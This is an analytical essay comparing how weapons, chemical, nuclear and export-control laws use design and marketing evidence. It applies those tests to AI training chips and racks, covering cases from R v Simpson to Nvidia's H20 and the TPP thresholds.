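| The holder intends it for frontier training (as for toxic chemicals) | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Yes |
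| "Designed, constructed or used" for it (as for chemical factories) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia advertises its rack for frontier pretraining as well as inference. A rule that applies when training is "one of" a product's design purposes would therefore cover the rack, but a rule that applies only when a product is "primarily" designed for training probably wouldn't. A supplier that says its products have many uses is in effect asking for the incendiary protocol's test, under which a second purpose can be enough to exempt a product.

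The nuclear lists suggest treating a chip and a cluster differently. A single accelerator is like a strong aluminum tube. A government can control either one by its measurements but can't tell from them what it is for. A network that links 134,000 accelerators for one training job is more like a finished centrifuge. Quantity would also be some evidence of purpose, but weaker evidence than it is for chemicals, because a lab with 100,000 accelerators might be using them to answer customers' questions, whereas ten tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation.

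The tubes are a warning especially to critics who want to show that a rack of 72 linked GPUs is for frontier training. They should first check how well the rack suits inference, as the CIA should have checked how well the tubes suited the rocket. If they accept a supplier's talk of frontier training as evidence of the rack's purpose, they should also be careful about dismissing its talk of climate models as a cover story.

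Supplying a chip that met every one of these tests would not in itself be wrongdoing. The treaties classify objects and bind states. A company can legitimately sell centrifuge rotors, which are especially designed for enriching uranium, to an inspected civilian plant. The rotors' design means only that the sale needs conditions. A similar rule for AI might let suppliers sell frontier training clusters only to customers who accept monitoring, and a supplier could agree to that without admitting wrongdoing.

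Centrifuges, however, have never been exempt from the rule, even though most of the uranium they process worldwide ends up in power stations. Treaties also have some effect on sellers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to criminalize the activities the convention prohibits, for both people and companies. National law then determines whether a particular seller has committed that crime and what the seller must have known or wanted.

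## How firearms and offensive-weapon law uses design and marketing

National knife and gun laws were dealing with objects that have both harmless and violent uses long before anyone argued about AI chips. Courts in Britain and the United States readily use an object's design to decide whether it is a weapon, but they have been much more reluctant to hold its maker responsible for a crime on that basis.

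### Made, adapted or intended

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 makes it an offence in England and Wales to carry an offensive weapon in public without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. Section 1(4) covers any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person" and any other article that the carrier intends to use that way. In *Offensive weapons*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook, Ormerod and Laird (2021) give examples of articles made, adapted or intended for causing injury and explain what a prosecutor must prove for each.

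| The article | Examples | What the prosecution must prove about the carrier's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Made for causing injury | Bayonet, knuckleduster, flick knife | Nothing |
| Adapted for causing injury | Bottle broken for the purpose, chair leg studded with nails | Nothing |
| Neither, but carried for that use | Cricket bat, pickaxe handle, drum of pepper | That the carrier intended to injure someone |

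If an article was made or adapted to injure, the prosecution only has to prove that the defendant had it in public. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Offensive Weapons, Knives, Bladed and Pointed Articles*, this includes proving that he knew he had it, so he isn't guilty if someone slipped a knuckleduster into his pocket without his knowledge. The defendant then has to prove that he probably had a good excuse. If the article wasn't made or adapted to injure, such as a cricket bat, the prosecution also has to prove that he intended to hurt someone with it, and recklessness isn't enough.

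Under the Act, proof of the maker's purpose can replace proof of the carrier's intention. This use of design evidence is unusual because it counts against a person who probably never met the designer.

In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal inferred that purpose from a weapon's design, holding that every flick knife is made for causing injury. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that manufacturers plainly design these knives to stay hidden in a hand or pocket and then open with as little delay for the attacker, and as little warning for the victim, as possible. In his words, "they betray the purpose for which they were made". Since then, judges have been able to tell juries that a flick knife is an offensive weapon, so prosecutors don't have to prove it in each case.

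Lord Lane quoted an earlier judge who had said that some people use flick knives innocently, but that anyone carrying one would find it very hard to persuade a court that he had it for an innocent purpose. An innocent purpose can therefore excuse a particular carrier, but it doesn't change how the law classifies the knife.

The Court of Appeal later considered a flick knife that was also a cigarette lighter. The lawyer for the woman who had carried it argued that an object made for two purposes can't be an offensive weapon in itself. May (2011) rejected this argument in *R v Vasili*, writing that a flick knife doesn't stop being one because it is also a lighter, and that it is just as dangerous as one without a lighter.

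That weakens a supplier's argument that a product with many uses can't have been made for any one of them. But the knife and the lighter were separate parts of one object, so the court could judge the blade without considering the lighter. In most AI chips, the same multipliers do both training and inference. A closer comparison may be the sheath knife, which some people carry as a tool and others as a weapon. Courts let the jury decide whether a particular sheath knife was made for causing injury, because that depends on the kind of knife.

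The definition of an offensive weapon doesn't mention capability. In *R v Samuels* (2016), the trial judge told the jury that articles were offensive weapons if they were "capable of causing injury", a test that would cover almost everything in a kitchen. The Court of Appeal restated the definition, which it called "straightforward and simple".

What counts as adapting something is less clear. One court thought that unscrewing a pool cue to hit people with the butt end might be enough. Ormerod and Laird think this goes too far. They also argue that a milk bottle broken by accident hasn't been adapted for causing injury, even though it now cuts as well as one broken on purpose. If they are right, adapting an object requires a purpose as well as a physical change.

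When the carrier's own intention is the issue, its timing matters. In April 2025, two men were fighting in a Bournemouth street when a passer-by handed one of them the other's crutch. The man who took it hit his opponent with it within a second or two. A jury convicted him of assault and of having an offensive weapon. In *R v Kalinga*, Hickinbottom (2026) quashed the weapon conviction because taking the crutch and deciding to use it were part of the assault. He contrasted this with the case of a man who left his house with a cricket bat and walked 30 metres to join a fight, and so had carried the bat while intending to hurt someone.

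In 1958 a judge suggested a simpler approach: look at what the defendant did with the object and assume he had been carrying it for that purpose. Later courts decided that this went too far. Under that approach, a carpenter who lost his temper and hit someone with a hammer from his tool bag would have been carrying a weapon all day. How people use an object is some evidence of why they had it, but it isn't conclusive, and it is even weaker evidence of why someone else made it.

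### Knives sold for combat

British law also regulates how companies advertise knives. Section 1 of the *Knives Act 1997* makes it an offence to market a knife in a way that suggests it is "suitable for combat", or that is otherwise likely to encourage people to use it violently. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone was stabbed or that the knife differs from others on sale. A company that legally sells a knife as a camping tool could break the law by marketing the same knife for fighting.

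In 2016 the government made words and pictures part of the definition of a weapon when it banned "zombie knives", which had a cutting edge, a serrated edge, and images or words suggesting that the knife was for violence. CPS guidance advises leaving it to magistrates to decide whether a particular slogan suggests this. Sellers got around the ban by leaving the slogans off. In September 2024 a new ban took effect that covers similar knives based on physical features such as blade length, whether or not anything is written on them. Any rule that defined training hardware by its advertising would have the same weakness, because a supplier could escape it by rewriting a product page.

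### Pipe bombs and beaver dams

American federal law treats explosives much as British law treats offensive weapons. The National Firearms Act makes it a crime to possess an unregistered "destructive device", which includes bombs, grenades, mines and any combination of parts "either designed or intended" for making one. The definition excludes any device "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon". Without that exclusion, a quarry's blasting charges might be illegal.

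Courts have had to decide how to treat an object that could be either a tool or a weapon. A Texas state trooper searching Thomas Harbarger's truck found a piece of bamboo about seven and a half inches long, with a fuse at one end and pennies glued over the other. It contained Pyrodex, a gunpowder substitute that some convenience stores sell. Harbarger said it was left over from several he had used to remove beaver dams. A jury convicted him of possessing a destructive device, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

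*United States v. Harbarger* (Jones 2022) reversed the conviction, using a rule from *United States v. Johnson* (Ripple 1998). In *Johnson*, a maintenance worker had packed two plastic pipes with nails and firework powder and left them in the store where he worked. He wanted to present evidence that they were hoaxes and that he had planned to find them himself and look like a hero. The court held that the trial judge was right to exclude this evidence. Under the rule, the law covers a device suited only to destruction because of its design, whatever the owner's motives. If a device has both innocent and destructive uses, the government must prove that the owner meant to use it destructively.

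Jones did not accept the government expert's argument that Harbarger's bamboo stick must be illegal because it had no "commercial application". A homemade device can be useless to any business without being a weapon, just as a badly designed chip could be poor at every known use of chips without having been designed for a harmful one.

She also criticized the government for hardly testing the stick. An agent had burned some of the powder, but nobody had measured how much there was or built a copy to see what it did. In a Florida case, a man said his plastic pipe bombs were for entertainment and would sink in water before going off with a flash. Government experts built copies, which floated and threw fragments up to 200 feet. The tests showed that the devices were dangerous and didn't suit the harmless purpose their maker claimed.

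American courts don't entirely agree on when an owner's intention matters. In 1972 one federal appeals court held that the statute didn't cover commercial dynamite, so the owner's intention couldn't make it illegal. Another held that year that four sticks of black powder, taped together and kept with blasting caps, could be a destructive device depending on their intended use. The Ninth Circuit's *Firearms—Destructive Devices—Component Parts*, a model jury instruction for the western states, requires proof that the defendant "intended to use the components as a weapon".

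### The pistol brace rule

The same act has also covered rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches, but not ordinary pistols. A gun counts as a rifle under the act only if it is designed and intended "to be fired from the shoulder". That gave gun companies a reason to sell short weapons that were officially pistols.

In 2012 a company asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) about a "stabilizing brace", an attachment for the back of a heavy pistol. The company said the brace would help people with disabilities or limited strength fire the pistol safely. ATF decided that the brace didn't turn a pistol into a rifle. Other companies then developed braces of many shapes, and a shooter could put some of them against the shoulder like a rifle stock.

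In January 2023 ATF issued a rule for telling the two apart. As ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2026) describes it, the rule first asked whether the attachment had enough surface to let someone fire from the shoulder. If so, ATF would consider six other things:

- whether the gun's weight or length was similar to a rifle's
- whether the distance from the trigger to the back of the gun was similar to a rifle's
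- whether its sights worked only when the shooter held it at the shoulder
- whether the gun needed the part with the surface in order to work
- how the manufacturer marketed it, directly or indirectly
- how people were likely to use it in practice

Including the marketing made some sense. If a company describes its brace as a forearm support but fills its catalog with pictures of people firing from the shoulder, the pictures are good evidence of how it expects customers to use the brace, and perhaps of what its engineers were trying to make possible.

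The rule hardly ever took effect. Gun owners and manufacturers sued within weeks, and a federal court in Texas struck it down nationwide in June 2024, finding all six factors "impermissibly vague". In August the Eighth Circuit appeals court objected that ATF had never explained how much surface was too much, how it would evaluate marketing materials, or whose use of a gun would count as representative. The Fifth Circuit appeals court had already warned that the last two factors could make an owner a criminal because of what strangers said or did.

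Advertising may still be relevant to design purpose after these rulings. The Eighth Circuit accepted that an agency may weigh many factors together if it defines and explains them. ATF had listed the right kinds of evidence without saying how it would weigh them together, so the owner of a braced pistol couldn't tell whether he had to register it.

The government dropped its appeal in July 2025. In April 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter (Cassidy 2026) that ATF was still trying to enforce the theory behind the rule. In May, ATF proposed to repeal the rule and go back to judging each gun by the statute's text, but it doesn't seem to have completed the repeal. ATF says it never actively enforced the rule.

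The dispute has since lost most of its practical importance. Congress cut the tax on short-barreled rifles to zero, and in August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that without the tax, the government couldn't require people to register them. In October the Justice Department stopped enforcing registration, except in about 15 states whose own laws depend on the federal process, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Owners must still register machine guns and destructive devices.

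### Mexico's case against the gun makers

In the examples so far, design and marketing helped determine how the law classifies an object. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico instead used them to argue that American gun companies shared responsibility for other people's crimes.

Mexico has only one gun store and issues very few gun permits, but its drug cartels are well armed, often with guns from the United States. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal law, blocks most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. It allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and that violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done this by aiding and abetting dealers who illegally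 sold guns to traffickers.

Its main allegations were that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to impose controls that would have prevented this (such as a ban on bulk sales), and designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. On the last point, Mexico cited "military style" weapons such as the AR-15 rifle and .50 caliber sniper rifles, pistols with Spanish names such as Colt's Super El Jefe, and serial numbers that criminals could easily remove.

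A district court dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the decisions about design and marketing "add nothing of consequence". Military-style rifles are widely legal and bought by many ordinary consumers, and the AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country. The manufacturers don't become accomplices just because cartel members like the same guns. The Spanish names, Kagan reasoned, might likewise appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Federal law doesn't require manufacturers to make serial numbers impossible to remove, and failing to do so doesn't show that they had joined in anyone's crime.

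The other allegations failed for different reasons. To aid and abet a crime, a person has to take part in it as something he wants to bring about. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The manufacturers mostly sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and they treated dishonest dealers no differently from honest ones, which showed indifference at worst. Failing to police the dealers didn't amount to helping them, either.

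Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company sold morphine by mail directly to a small-town doctor and offered discounts to encourage him to buy more, though it could see he was breaking the law because he ordered far more than any honest practice could need. The conviction stood even though morphine had plenty of proper medical uses and the company hadn't designed it for addicts.

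The ruling on design is narrower than it sounds. Kagan said that these designs didn't show what their makers wanted, because they suited lawful customers just as well, but she didn't say that a product's design can never show this. The designs failed the earlier requirement for inferring a purpose, that a feature be useless for other purposes. A gun with a feature that only a trafficker could want would have been a harder case.

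### The Sandy Hook families and Remington

Another group of plaintiffs got further by suing over the advertising. In December 2012 a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, an AR-15-type rifle that his mother had bought legally. Several families sued the company behind Bushmaster, which later became known as Remington.

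At first the families relied mainly on the rifle's design. They argued that it was a military weapon unsuitable for civilians, so selling it to the public at all was negligent. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2019 because the company hadn't known that the buyer was likely to misuse the rifle. It also rejected a related claim, that such sales were an unfair trade practice, because the families had brought it too late.

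However, the court voted four to three to allow a narrower claim. The families said Remington had violated Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices by advertising the rifle for attacking people. One advertisement read: "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." The court held that the 2005 federal law didn't block this claim, because the state's law applied to the marketing of guns. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal. In February 2022 the families of nine victims settled for $73 million, which the company's insurers paid.

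The Sandy Hook case differs from Mexico's mostly in who was accused of breaking the law. Mexico said the manufacturers had helped dealers break the law, so it had to connect the manufacturers to the dealers' crimes. The Sandy Hook families said Remington itself had broken the law, so they didn't have to show that it wanted anyone to attack a school. Similarly, a prosecutor under the Knives Act doesn't have to show that a knife seller wanted a stabbing.

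Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the advertisements were illegal or whether they had influenced the killer. Their influence would have been difficult to prove, since he was dead and hadn't bought the rifle. The case shows that advertising can be enough to get a claim past a court's early objections, but it doesn't show that advertising is enough to win.

### Training hardware and its owner

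A flick knife's design is enough to make it an offensive weapon, whoever carries it. But a crime is something a particular person did at a particular time, and design alone hasn't made a manufacturer a party to it. Even with flick knives, which have been illegal to make or sell in Britain since 1959, a manufacturer who breaks that law is guilty of making the knives, not of the stabbings committed with them.

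Legislators could define frontier training systems much as they define offensive weapons. A large cluster of Google's TPU 8t chips on the Virgo network would probably qualify as made for the purpose, and by the reasoning in *Vasili*, its ability to run finished models wouldn't change that. A lab that bought gaming cards and rebuilt them into a training cluster would have adapted them. A single accelerator would be more like the bamboo stick, so a regulator would have to find out what its owner planned to do with it.

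The 1953 Act also suggests that the owner of a purpose-built cluster should have to explain what it is for, and could do so by showing that it runs climate models or answers customers' questions. A university with 64 chips wouldn't have to explain anything unless there was evidence that it planned something dangerous. This would be a fair use of design evidence, because large purpose-built clusters are few and their owners know what they run on them. If the regulator also wanted to count advertising, the brace rule shows why it should say how. Most suppliers now advertise the same system for training and inference, so a vague rule would leave everyone unsure which claim mattered.

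Whether a supplier shares responsibility for what the owner does is a separate question, and the Mexico ruling helps some suppliers more than others. Its reasoning protects the maker of gaming cards almost completely, since millions of ordinary people buy them to play games, but it protects Google less because ordinary consumers don't buy groups of 9,600 linked chips. Large suppliers also deal directly with AI labs and sometimes send engineers to help them. In that respect they look more like the company that sold the morphine than the gun manufacturers, whose guns reached traffickers through distributors and dealers.

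A better answer for suppliers is that nobody can aid and abet a lawful activity. The doctor was breaking the law when he passed on the morphine, but a lab that trains a frontier model generally isn't. Critics who think such training is reckless could call the supplier an accomplice only if a law prohibited the training, or at least prohibited doing it without certain precautions. Under such a law, a supplier that kept designing clusters for a lab it knew was breaking the law would be in serious trouble, mainly because of what it knew and how closely it worked with the lab, both of which the design would help to prove.

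A special statute also protected the gun manufacturers, and chip suppliers have no such protection. Someone harmed by an AI model could therefore sue a supplier for ordinary negligence without first showing that the supplier had knowingly broken a law. Such a suit might still fail, and the American cases against the internet provider Cox and the equipment maker Cisco are closer guides than the gun cases to how courts treat technology companies.

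The Remington case is harder to apply to the chip suppliers' present advertising. Google's promise to cut the development of frontier models "from months to weeks" encourages something legal, while the families accused Remington of encouraging civilians to attack people. A closer parallel would be a supplier that advertised its cluster as a way to train large models without the authorities noticing. Proving that the advertisement had an effect might be easier than in the Remington case, because an AI lab compares suppliers' claims carefully before it spends billions of dollars and keeps records of why it chose one.

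## How export controls decide what a product was designed for

ATF's rule on pistol braces failed in court partly because it didn't make clear how the agency would weigh a gun's features against its marketing. American export officials use the same kinds of evidence, but they have written out the steps for using it.

A company needs a license to send certain goods to certain countries. The State Department keeps a list of military goods, and the Commerce Department keeps a list of other goods, most of which also have civilian uses. Many entries give measurements, and some cover only items "specially designed" for a function or for use in a listed product. The phrase resembles "especially designed or prepared" in nuclear law, but it has a detailed definition. Commerce's definition took effect in October 2013, and the State Department's is essentially the same, according to the *Specially Designed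 FAQs* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's controls.

### What the test catches

Officials describe the test as "catch and release". It catches an item in either of two ways:

1. As a result of its development, the item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a list entry describes.
2. The item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed product.

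The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* uses a garage-door opener as an example to explain "peculiarly responsible". One entry on the Commerce list covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that makes another machine act, so someone could connect it to a bomb. But it works only at short range, and its coding is simpler than detonating devices usually require, so the entry doesn't cover it. The entry would cover a device whose developers gave it a longer range, coding that resists interference, and signals specific to blasting caps.

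So an item's developers must have given it the properties that the controlled job particularly needs. It isn't enough that the item could do the job. This test is close to requiring a feature to be useless for other purposes before we treat it as evidence of a designer's aim, but it is less strict because, under the guidance, different products may share these properties.

The rule for parts covers far more. A fighter jet contains thousands of ordinary screws and washers, and all of them are parts for use in a listed product. Without exceptions, a hardware supplier might need a license to export them.

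### What the test releases

The exceptions, called releases, apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. *Specially designed*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists five releases for military goods.

| Release | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Official decision | The government has already ruled that the part belongs under Commerce's rules |
| Minor parts | The part is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar item |
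| Production | The part matches one used in an unlisted product that is or was in production |
| Mixed use | The developer knew that the part would go into both listed and unlisted products |
| General purpose | The developer had no knowledge that the part was for a particular product or type of product |

The last of these is the closest thing in export law to the general-purpose defense. It covers a "general purpose commodity", and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft. A company can't use this release for a valve it developed for one model of fighter jet, or even for aircraft in general, because the release excludes parts developed for a single type of product.

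The company also can't qualify by deliberately avoiding the facts. Under the arms regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from the avoidance. For example, if every customer for a new valve builds fighter jets, the valve's developer would struggle to claim it had no type of product in mind.

A company can't use the general-purpose or mixed-use release without documents from the time of development, even if its claim about the product's purpose is true. Under the arms regulations, these documents may include design concepts, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications, and contracts. They must establish the claim when read together, so one helpful sentence in a patent wouldn't outweigh several contracts with a missile maker.

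This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows why it designed the part. That seems fair, because critics of chip suppliers have to infer a designer's reasons from announcements and circuit diagrams, while the supplier has the engineers' plans and can choose which ones to publish.

The rule about timing also helps determine which supplier advertisements count as evidence. A marketing plan written while engineers were still choosing a chip's features is evidence of what they were trying to build. An advertisement written after they finished wouldn't count by itself, although it might repeat what an earlier plan said. Sales after development don't count either. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that a part's first use and main market are irrelevant to these two releases, because the company meets or fails the conditions during development. The truck maker whose trucks turned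 out to be popular with mining companies would be safe under this rule for its existing model, but might not be for a new one.

Official guidance sets two limits on how much design history matters. One is that finished products, which the rules call end items, get no releases. The only test for them is the question about peculiarly responsible properties, so a company can't get a finished machine released with documents showing that it also had innocent customers in mind.

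The other limit, the production release, helps exporters. It releases a part from control if the part is now used in ordinary products in production, "regardless of the original design intent". For example, a part that engineers developed for a missile 20 years ago may now be in pickup trucks. Requiring a license for it would achieve little, since anyone could take one out of a truck. However, the exported part must be essentially the same as the one in the ordinary product. If a company reshapes a civilian aircraft's fuel pump only to fit it into a military aircraft, the release still applies, but it doesn't if the company also uses stronger materials so that the pump works at higher pressure.

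### The test applied to a chip and a rack

Some export entries for chip-making equipment and software depend on the term "specially designed", but the neighboring entries for AI chips don't. We can still see how the test would work by imagining a list that covered "computer systems for training frontier models" and their components.

An accelerator is a component because it is useful only inside a larger machine. The test would therefore catch Google's TPU 8t as a component for use in a listed system. The general-purpose release wouldn't apply, because Google's engineers clearly had a type of system in mind. Google named large-scale pre-training as the chip's primary workload and set the bandwidth of the surrounding network to suit that work.

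Nvidia would probably fail to get the general-purpose release for its Rubin GPU too, since it developed the GPU for AI data centers. It would have a much better chance with the mixed-use release, because it sells the same GPU both in a rack for frontier pre-training and inference and in the NVL4, a smaller system for scientific simulation. If its development documents show that it planned this from the start, the GPU qualifies for the release. Nvidia's best argument under this test would therefore be that it developed the GPU for several purposes, including ordinary ones, rather than for no particular purpose.

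Google might also avoid the control through the production release. It now offers the 8t's silicon as the 8tx, for confidential inference. Once a product like that is in production and not on the imaginary list, the release would cover the 8t if the two chips have the same function and performance. Google wouldn't need to produce any documents, and its original reasons for designing the chip wouldn't matter.

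A rack-scale system, by contrast, is an end item, because it is ready to use once someone supplies power. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives computers as an example. Nvidia therefore couldn't exempt its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack by pointing to customers who use it for inference. It would have to argue that the rack's properties aren't peculiarly responsible for frontier training.

Whether that worked would depend on the entry's wording. If the entry described 72 accelerators exchanging data at a certain speed, the rack's links would be responsible for that performance, however customers used the rack. If the entry described the function of training a frontier model, Nvidia could reply that one rack can't do this in any useful time. That reply wouldn't help a company exporting a complete cluster of TPU 8t chips on Google's Virgo network.

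The releases make sense for parts because the catch covers so many of them, but they make the test a poor way to judge blame. A chip whose designers mainly wanted to speed up frontier training could be released because they also planned to sell it to a climate laboratory.

### Total processing performance

The Commerce Department controls AI chips mostly by their speed rather than their purpose. Entry 3A090 on its export control list covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The department created both entries in October 2022 and revised them a year later because it was concerned that China would train AI models to help design weapons, plan military operations and carry out cyberattacks.

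These rules serve national security and don't determine whether a supplier is to blame for what its customers do. Nvidia needs a license to ship an H100 to Beijing but not to Texas, where an American lab may use it to train a frontier model.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can handle several lengths, the formula uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Chipmakers usually count both operations in the speeds they advertise, so one can usually multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length. Speeds based on the chip skipping some of the arithmetic don't count.

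The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. This keeps a supplier from changing a chip's legal status by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuits in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added it so that customers couldn't get around the limit by buying more, smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, but four would together match one H100. Their density would still be about 19, the same as the H100's, so the rule would cover them.

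| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The next table applies these measures to Nvidia's products, using its published speeds and chip sizes. The H20 is a data center chip that Nvidia made for China. The other three listed after the H100 are smaller products from one generation.

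| Product | Made for | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 | Data centers | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 661 | About 5,285 | 8.7 |
| L4 | Data centers | 242 | About 1,940 | 6.6 |
| RTX 4070 | Games | 233 | About 1,865 | 6.3 |

TPP doesn't measure what a chip was designed for. A chip for physicists that did 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second would reach the limit of 4,800 even if it had no circuits for AI. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, scores about 50,400, and its inference chip, the 8i, about 40,400, so both are far over the limit. The top-of-the-range gaming card is over it too.

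### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

A note to 3A090 makes purpose relevant again by excluding from the entry any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the new limits from covering more chips made for other uses as technology improved. Gaming cards get faster every few years, and without the note, ordinary ones would soon need licenses.

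Nvidia built the L4 and the RTX 4070 around the same chip design, and they are about equally fast. Both exceed a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, which would put them in 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph. But the note exempts the RTX 4070 because it is a gaming card. Under the 2023 rule, the L4 needed a license for China, which officials would normally refuse.

This real case resembles our earlier example of two equally fast chips, one for games and one for training, which we used to test how much design purpose matters. Capability alone can't explain why the law treats the L4 and the RTX 4070 differently. A better explanation is that officials expect most gaming cards to end up in gaming computers, so a license requirement would burden many harmless sales to prevent a few dangerous ones. On this explanation, design purpose matters because it helps predict where chips will go.

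That sign matters less for faster chips. At a TPP of 4,800 or more, the note no longer applies, so 3A090 covers the RTX 4090 even though Nvidia made it for games. But the 2023 rule let exporters send such cards to China without a license if they notified the government, which had 25 days to object. Data center chips of the same speed didn't qualify for this procedure.

Because of the word "or", either designing or marketing a chip for data centers is enough to count. A supplier that designed a chip for data centers can't avoid control by deleting the word "datacenter" from its product page, as sellers of zombie knives left off the slogans. A supplier that designed a card for games can't avoid control either if it then markets the card for servers. The clause concerns data centers rather than training, so a chip built only to answer search queries in a data center would count just as much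 as one built for frontier training.

It can be hard to tell what a chip is for before it is finished. In January 2025 the department therefore required the factories that make advanced chips to presume that a chip belongs in 3A090.a and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, that its designer designed or marketed it for data centers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the department did this because some designers may lie about a chip's performance and contracts can prevent a factory from examining the design files. The department preferred facts that a factory or packaging company could check, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

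A factory can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer has official approval or meets the conditions for temporary trust, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms its transistor count. The first list of approved designers included Nvidia, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which design some of the most tightly controlled chips. They qualified because officials considered them unlikely to lie about their chips or let the chips reach forbidden customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later gave other designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for approval.

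### "A general purpose computer"

Entry 4A090 reverses the general-purpose defense by excluding specialized machines. When a company asked for confirmation that a specialized appliance containing a controlled chip wouldn't count as a computer, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that an item under 4A090 "must be a general purpose computer". It gave DNA sequencers and network security appliances as examples of machines it doesn't classify as computers. An exporter therefore first has to decide what kind of machine it has, without considering the chip inside.

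A product must therefore be general-purpose to be controlled under this entry. If Nvidia argued that its racks were general-purpose, it would help show that 4A090 covers them. A supplier might be better off claiming that its rack was an appliance that could only train models.

That claim would almost certainly fail. The department seems to call a machine general-purpose if its owner can choose what programs it runs, which is true of a rack of GPUs. The term means something different in the general-purpose defense, so a rack can be a general-purpose computer to export officials and still have frontier training as one of its design purposes.

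The department also said it wouldn't classify a router or switch as a computer, and that 4A090 wasn't meant for telecommunications equipment. The AI chip entries therefore measure the chips but not the networks connecting them, even though the networks are better evidence that a system was designed for training.

### Chips redesigned for China

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, required a license for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but cut its links from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia then did the same with the H100, cutting its links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 to make the H800.

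The H800 was still useful for training, although exchanging gradients over its links takes more than twice as long as over the H100's. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped link speed from the limits and relied on TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

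Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 was below the separate density limit of 3.2. For gamers, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, just under the 4,800 at which gaming cards lose their exemption.

The H20 is an unusually clear case of a chip whose purpose we can infer from its specification. It uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Limiting the speed was costly and served no technical purpose, and Nvidia could have sold a much faster chip made from the same silicon. The only good explanation is that Nvidia wanted to sell the chip in China without a license.

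That doesn't make the H20 evidence of bad intent. A company that builds a moped to stay just under the legal speed limit is obeying the law, and a government that publishes an exact limit should expect engineers to design products just under it. The department called such designs "technical workarounds", but it changed the rules to stop them and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the old ones.

The H20 also revealed a weakness in TPP, which does not measure memory speed. The H20 reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it could generate up to about 57 tokens a second for a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 48 for the H100. The chip was poor at pre-training but very good at some kinds of inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds.

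### The H200 and remote access

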